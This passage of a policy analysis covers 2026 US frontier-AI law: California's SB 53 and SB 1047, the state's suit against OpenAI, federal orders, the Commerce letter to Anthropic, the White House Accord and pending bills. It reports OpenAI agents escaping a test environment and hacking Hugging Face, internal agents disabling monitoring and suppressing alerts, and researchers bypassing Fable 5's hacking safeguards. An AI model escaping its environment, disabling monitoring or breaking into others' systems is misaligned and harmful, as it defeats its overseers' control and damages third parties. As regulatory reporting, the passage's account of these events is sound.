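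State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill with a wider cyberattack clause, would have covered the July attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

In September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action.

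OpenAI's own proposal for SB 53 is more specific. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as asking that developers be required to monitor frontier models, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so it would cover an attack like the one in July. It would not cover a criminal's use of a model already on sale, and the quoted passage does not mention a duty to report incidents.

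### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit of 16 November avoids these obstacles. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance instead of SB 53, and neither requires 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives the fullest account of the claims. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. A public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. For this claim, Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is much easier to show than a catastrophe.

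Besides the Hugging Face hack, Bonta's allegations include access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and agents that gained administrator-level control of critical systems inside OpenAI. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

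The October disclosure resembles the deception category in SB 53. OpenAI was using those agents in its ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations might not help it. Under SB 53, though, Bonta would have to prove that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk, neither of which he needs to prove under the laws he chose.

*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to CBS News, he also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and notes that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If the court agrees that the attack was foreseeable, its reasoning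 could help a future case under SB 53, where a catastrophic risk also has to be foreseeable.

Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure is OpenAI's count of times it lost control of agents, not of confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. He also wants the company to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalty of $2,500 per violation applies to each defendant separately. He has named two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add up to 100 more. With two defendants, the estimated penalty for 80 violations would double from $200,000 to $400,000. This is still trivial for OpenAI, so the court orders and any surrendered profits matter far more.

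OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. No court has ruled on either claim.

The independent investigation did not cover some of the questions the suit depends on. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated the attack. OpenAI also limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. What OpenAI knew in May and how it responded may become public only if the case goes ahead and Bonta can demand the company's internal records.

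## What has the US federal government made binding?

No federal statute or executive order in force in early December 2026 requires developers to test frontier models for cyber offence or to make them safer before release. The federal government has twice imposed binding duties related to the subject. President Biden's administration required developers to report the results of their hacking tests, until President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump's Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, then lifted the restriction after 18 days. Trump's order on frontier models and the accord he signed with six companies both depend on voluntary cooperation.

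### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that excelled, or could easily be modified to excel, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, evading human control through deception, and "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

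The order required the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of adversarial testing. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, had written guidance on such testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests a company had run of a model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits for them. The order therefore covered hacking in its requirements as well as its definitions. But a company that had run no hacking tests had no results to report, and the order required neither safeguards nor official approval before release.

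In practice, training compute determined who had to report. Commerce was supposed to write technical conditions for the reporting duty. Until it did, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had a lower threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would have been exempt regardless of its hacking ability.

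Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to bind private companies. The act lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel reports from AI developers. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

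Biden's Commerce Department had issued another binding rule a week earlier. The AI Diffusion Rule mainly controlled exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless anyone could already download those weights. It was meant to keep powerful models away from rival states, so it restricted who could obtain a model and did not require any test of what the model could do.

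Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, still refers to a "non-enforcement policy", which suggests that the department had not yet formally repealed the rule.

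### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's first AI orders of his second term aimed to remove regulation. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) calls the June 2026 order a notable shift. Claude Mythos Preview prompted the order, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while companies wanted no more than 14. The White House nearly announced the measure in May but pulled back after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned Trump that it would slow innovation. The final order gives the government up to 30 days.

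The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. They first have to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This is a capability threshold, unlike the compute threshold in Biden's order.

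A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order provides no appeal and states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to what the text calls "other trusted partners". News reports, including Hürriyet's, describe the period as 30 days before public release, but the partners may get the model well before the public does. In a staged launch like that of Mythos Preview, officials would see the model before Apple or Microsoft did. The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, to help companies that run critical infrastructure defend themselves.

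Participation is voluntary, so a company could decline to submit its model, or submit it and release it the next day regardless of what the NSA found. The order gives officials no power to demand safeguards, and it states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but told reporters that the government must be able to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

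The order binds federal agencies. They had 30 days to strengthen the defence of government networks and form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs with companies that choose to take part. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction relies on existing criminal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it creates no new duties for developers.

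### How far the government has carried it out

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although the order classifies only the testing process, not the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast ...", an official said. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

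Some of the contents leaked the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither condition clearly. The framework exempts models with downloadable weights, which is a serious gap for cyber offence because the developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

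Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes the results more useful for judging the product, but the government sees the model late in development. OpenAI's unreleased prototype from the July attack would probably not have gone through the process.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. A day earlier, a group of advocacy organisations had asked Trump to release it, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders also no longer get reports on AI model reviews from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. Officials told CAISI to pause the reports while the administration carried out the order,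 according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on unnamed sources quoted by The Wall Street Journal.

The Next Web argues that classified tests, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview amount to a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies cannot challenge publicly. On paper this is wrong, since any developer can refuse, but what happened to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order makes it look more plausible.

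### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

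On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access to one. The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence.

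Anthropic also disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can check it by running the same prompts on models anyone can use. Anthropic adds that CAISI, which is part of the department that had sent the letter, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

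The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Another letter on 30 June removed the requirement entirely for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

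By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious ways of bypassing the safeguards, and set aside computing power for official testing. Anthropic presented these promises as its own commitments, and they resemble steps that the June order invited but did not require companies to take.

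OpenAI received no such letter, at least publicly, but the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed and called the limit a short-term step. It's hard to know how voluntary this was, since OpenAI's main competitor had just been forced to turn off its best models.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

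Export law mostly covers goods and technical knowledge leaving the country, but it also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter is binding, since wilfully ignoring the requirement is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

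The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly mentions informing a person that they need a licence. The department's export regulations also let it require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

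Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown raises two objections to the authority itself. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no code or technology. Fable's users send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, so under that advice no export takes place. Mayer Brown also points to a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

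The ground based on military intelligence has a different problem, which is that the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere, as an essay published by the Harvard Law Review notes. A risk that Russian spies might use Mythos does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian accountant. The essay adds that Anthropic could have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available. It seems to me that this argument would be weaker in court than the others, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy.

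Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issued the letter, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require a review, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A challenger could dispute the second claim, because the 2018 act allows interim controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. Skipping that process arguably undermines the first legal ground.

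Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The 2018 act shields export decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so the company had to argue, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether. The restriction ended a week later, leaving little for a judge to stop, and no court appears to have ruled on whether Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department could therefore impose the same kind of restriction again while its legality remains unsettled.

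### Why the letter was not a rule on cyber offence

Fable's hacking ability prompted the letter, but the legal duty it imposed depended on users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. The letter did not require Anthropic to run any tests or set a level of hacking ability above which a licence was needed, so other developers could not learn from it how to avoid receiving a similar letter.

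A general rule would also apply to every company with a comparable model. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the government applied export law selectively to a company it was already in a dispute with. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute doesn't prove that the letter was retaliation, and the request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about hacking, but nobody outside the government can rule retaliation out because the criteria haven't been published.

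R Street also describes the letter as the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. This is a fair description of the letter's effect, but the letter and the order are legally compatible. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing limits only its own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing statutes.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. The Commerce Department could do part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish an export control defining the technical features of concern, so that all developers would know the limit. If those features included hacking ability, as measured by tests, the control would be much closer to an AI-specific rule, though it would still cover only exports and foreign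 access.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of this.

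The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This wording describes the July break-ins better than anything in the state laws. The requirement applies both during training and after release, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

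The Accord is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the Accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Elon Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", although the text calls for independent auditors.

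The companies agreed on dates when they met officials on 3 December. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They will also announce by then how they plan to keep their models from unexpectedly getting into other systems. They committed to putting minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

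A company that missed these dates would not be fined. The companies hire their own auditors, and the Accord has no rules like Illinois's against financial ties between auditor and developer. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have carried out an audit could still be sued for deceiving the public, under the Federal Trade Commission Act or a state law like the one California is using against OpenAI. Because such a lawsuit would be over the false claim, a company that openly abandoned the Accord would be much harder to sue.

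The Accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In October, Trump created an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

### Federal action against state AI laws

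The federal government has made few binding rules of its own, and it has tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order for this purpose, titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq describes his earlier AI orders as "asserting federal preemption of state AI laws", but a president cannot displace state law by order alone. Under the US Constitution, that requires a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorises.

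The December order therefore works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers most burdensome. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules. The commission's power to do this is doubtful, because Congress created it to regulate communications.

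The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly require disclosure and reporting, so they could be challenged under the First Amendment as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a social media company that objected to telling California how it handled categories such as hate speech. A state could answer that reporting the results of a hacking test is far less like expressing an opinion than reporting how a company handles hate speech.

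The task force could also argue that one state's law burdens business across the country. That argument became harder to make after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's pork rules, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. There is no sign so far of a federal suit against any of the three frontier laws.

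Only Congress could quickly settle whether federal law pre-empts state AI laws, and it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House has since proposed legislation that would pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the proposal as not enacted.

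Congress also does not appear to have passed any statute that regulates the developers of frontier models. Its AI laws so far are narrower. For example, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. The annual defence act of December 2025 is closer to the subject because it directs the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI systems it buys, but those standards deal with model security, not cyber offence.

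## What do pending and failed bills propose?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill covered attacks on a power grid by people using a model and by models acting on their own. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Several bills now before Congress would restore parts of it or go further, for instance by having the National Security Agency (NSA) test models for hacking ability before release. None appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and those that don't become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

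### SB 1047

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Its duties depended on the risk of a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from one of several causes. The enacted state laws set the damage threshold at $1 billion.

One of the causes listed in SB 1047 was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, the clause covered a model that "conducts or instructs" such an attack. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* mentions only instructions, which had to be precise. If a gang got exact steps from a model for shutting down a city's water supply and carried them out by hand, SB 1047 would have counted the attack. The enacted laws exclude it because people direct it.

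The clause also counted a series of attacks together, which would have avoided the disputes that could arise under the enacted laws over what counts as a single incident. For targets other than critical infrastructure, such as a car maker, the bill had a separate clause. It covered models that act with "limited" human oversight and do something that would be a crime if a person did it. "Limited" oversight is easier to prove than "no meaningful" oversight, which is the standard in the enacted laws.

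An earlier version of the bill addressed capability more directly. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the test was whether someone could use the model to cause $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in a way that would be significantly harder without the model.

The final version of SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a model and to test the model before releasing it. The developer had to take reasonable care in testing to detect the risk of critical harm, as thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* notes. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), which supported the bill, stresses that companies would write their own protocols, much as they write their own frameworks under the later laws. But the bill also barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable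 risk of critical harm, so a company could have broken the law even if it fully followed a weak protocol. SB 53, which California passed instead, lacks this safeguard.

Before training a model, the developer also had to be able to shut it down completely. This duty covered every copy under the developer's control, but not copies other people had downloaded. Companies that rent out large computing clusters similarly had to be able to cut off a customer's training run, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The ability to shut down a model would have been useful in July 2026, but only once OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

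State senator Scott Wiener has claimed that his bill would have covered that attack. The cyberattack clause probably would not have, because Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure and nobody has reported $500 million in damage. The reporting duty fits his claim better. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if nobody had been hurt. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* describes such an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The possible causes included a model doing something no user had asked for.

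Fortune (2024) reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio considered the bill "a positive and reasonable step", while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that it would harm smaller developers. Much of the dispute was about modified models. A company that fine-tuned another developer's model would have been responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care against harmful versions of its model that others might make. This duty would have been a burden where hacking is concerned, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and a developer cannot take back published weights.

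Newsom's veto message of 29 September 2024 objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to cover. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people use a model and applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. Later evidence on hacking partly supports him, since Anthropic says even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code that had caused alarm about Fable 5. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, also starts at 10^26 operations, so his main objection applies equally to that law.

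### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). It came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June. The bill (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) repeats much of California's wording but changes it in ways that matter for hacking.

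One change is to the clause on weapons, under which a catastrophic risk would include a model helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available. The clause on cyberattacks still applies only when there is no meaningful human oversight, but the weapons clause applies even when a person is in charge. If a criminal has a model write ransomware and then does $2 billion in damage with it, that meets the definition. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". Ransomware and code that exploits an unknown flaw surely count, but a plan for tricking employees into revealing their passwords probably doesn't.

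The words "not publicly available" could also cause trouble, because a developer could argue, much as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that help anyone can get from another model is publicly available. The bill keeps California's exclusion for public information, which rules out that argument when the help is only information, but writing working ransomware for somebody goes beyond providing information.

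The FRONTIER Act's change to incident reporting is simpler and probably more important. It drops the states' condthat a loss of control must cause death or injury before developers have to report it. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the July attack to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois. Any frontier developer, not just large ones, could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

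Other duties would apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that took in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded laboratory with few customers would count, although it would fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor every year. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set the framework's minimum requirements, which could include hacking tests.

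For companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill adds "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), private bodies that need a licence from Commerce. Commerce would examine their methods and their independence from the AI industry. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, an IVO would also judge whether a company's framework is good enough. Its work would extend to models the company uses only internally.

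The IVO would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion of that response. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill itself wouldn't fine a company for rejecting a fix, though Commerce's regulations could make some fixes compulsory.

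IVOs would apply a cost-benefit test. A company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Take a model with benefits of $20 billion a year and a 1% chance each year of enabling a $100 billion cyberattack:

expected loss = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

The model passes the test easily. It would pass even if a cheap filter could cut the chance of an attack to 0.1%, because the test compares the benefits with the remaining risk, regardless of whether the company could reduce that risk further. A duty to take reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, would probably require the filter.

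The verification system would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have to hire an IVO within a year after Commerce licenses the first one that can take on the work. The whole process could easily take two years from enactment. If models' cyber capabilities doubled every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would grow about 34-fold in that time.

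The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The company could get a hearing on the provisional order and challenge the final one in court. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

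No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of catastrophic risk in any other way. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the June draft, argued that Congress should stop the government from improvising with legally questionable powers that give the affected company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make a letter like the one Anthropic received in June unenforceable if it was based on catastrophic risk, though Commerce might still be able to send one by citing foreign spies instead.

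The bill's effect on state law is its most disputed feature. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state could try to save its existing law by arguing that the law's obligations are not "new". General laws, including those California is using against OpenAI, would still apply.

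Technology companies complain about having to follow different rules in each state. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. That draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), whereas the bill as introduced has no time limit. The bill also doesn't delay pre-emption, so states might have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as it passed, up to a year before companies needed a federal framework.

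Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan has instead been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Its chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

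### Government testing before release

The American AI Security Act would put the NSA in charge of testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives this as the date of introduction, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, formally introduced it on 10 November. The bill is now before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

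The bill applies to "covered foundation models", and the Commerce Department would write the regulations for them with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before releasing such a model or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, the agency would check whether someone could use the model to launch a cyberattack or help build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. The agency would therefore test for the ability itself, without having to predict 50 casualties or decide how closely a person was supervising.

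The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The company could then generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA missed this deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects developers from a slow agency, but a shortage of testers at the NSA could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point on hacking, since the NSA knows attack methods that it can't share with a private auditor. The obvious objection is that compulsory reviews would slow innovation, a concern that also shaped Trump's June order. MeriTalk's account doesn't mention pre-empting state law, and an NSA review would not obviously conflict with the states' reporting rules.

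Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed compulsory testing a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers above a compute threshold to take part before releasing a model, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports. The threshold is 10^26 operations. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

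The Hawley-Blumenthal bill directs the department to test for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including threats to critical infrastructure, foreign adversaries' use of a model as a weapon, and loss of control. It has no clause specifically on cyberattacks. Most serious hacking would fit at least one of the listed categories, but officials would have to decide how much attention to give it.

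The Department of Energy makes some sense as the choice of agency because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and already have secure computers and staff with clearances. However, the department could demand a model's code and weights, and every extra copy of the weights would give thieves another target. The bill would not override state laws, and there is no sign that it has left committee.

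### Narrower bills and unpublished drafts

Only one of the proposals would require developers to report a model's hacking ability before anyone uses it. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. The bill would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous findings, including capabilities that could enable offensive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would choose which models to cover by capability instead of training compute. As the article describes it, the bill does not require developers to look for dangerous capabilities.

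Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, followed this with the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to build ways to shut down or slow their models, and let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown or slowdown. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists possible triggers, including loss of control and conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a tenth of the financial threshold in the state laws. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that companies should never deploy advanced models without a reliable off switch.

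The main AI bill being negotiated in the Senate may not cover cyberattacks. Majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would let the government block unsafe releases and would override state laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. But Cruz described the bill's subject as biological and nuclear threats, and as of mid-September the negotiators had not published a text that would show whether it covers cyberattacks.

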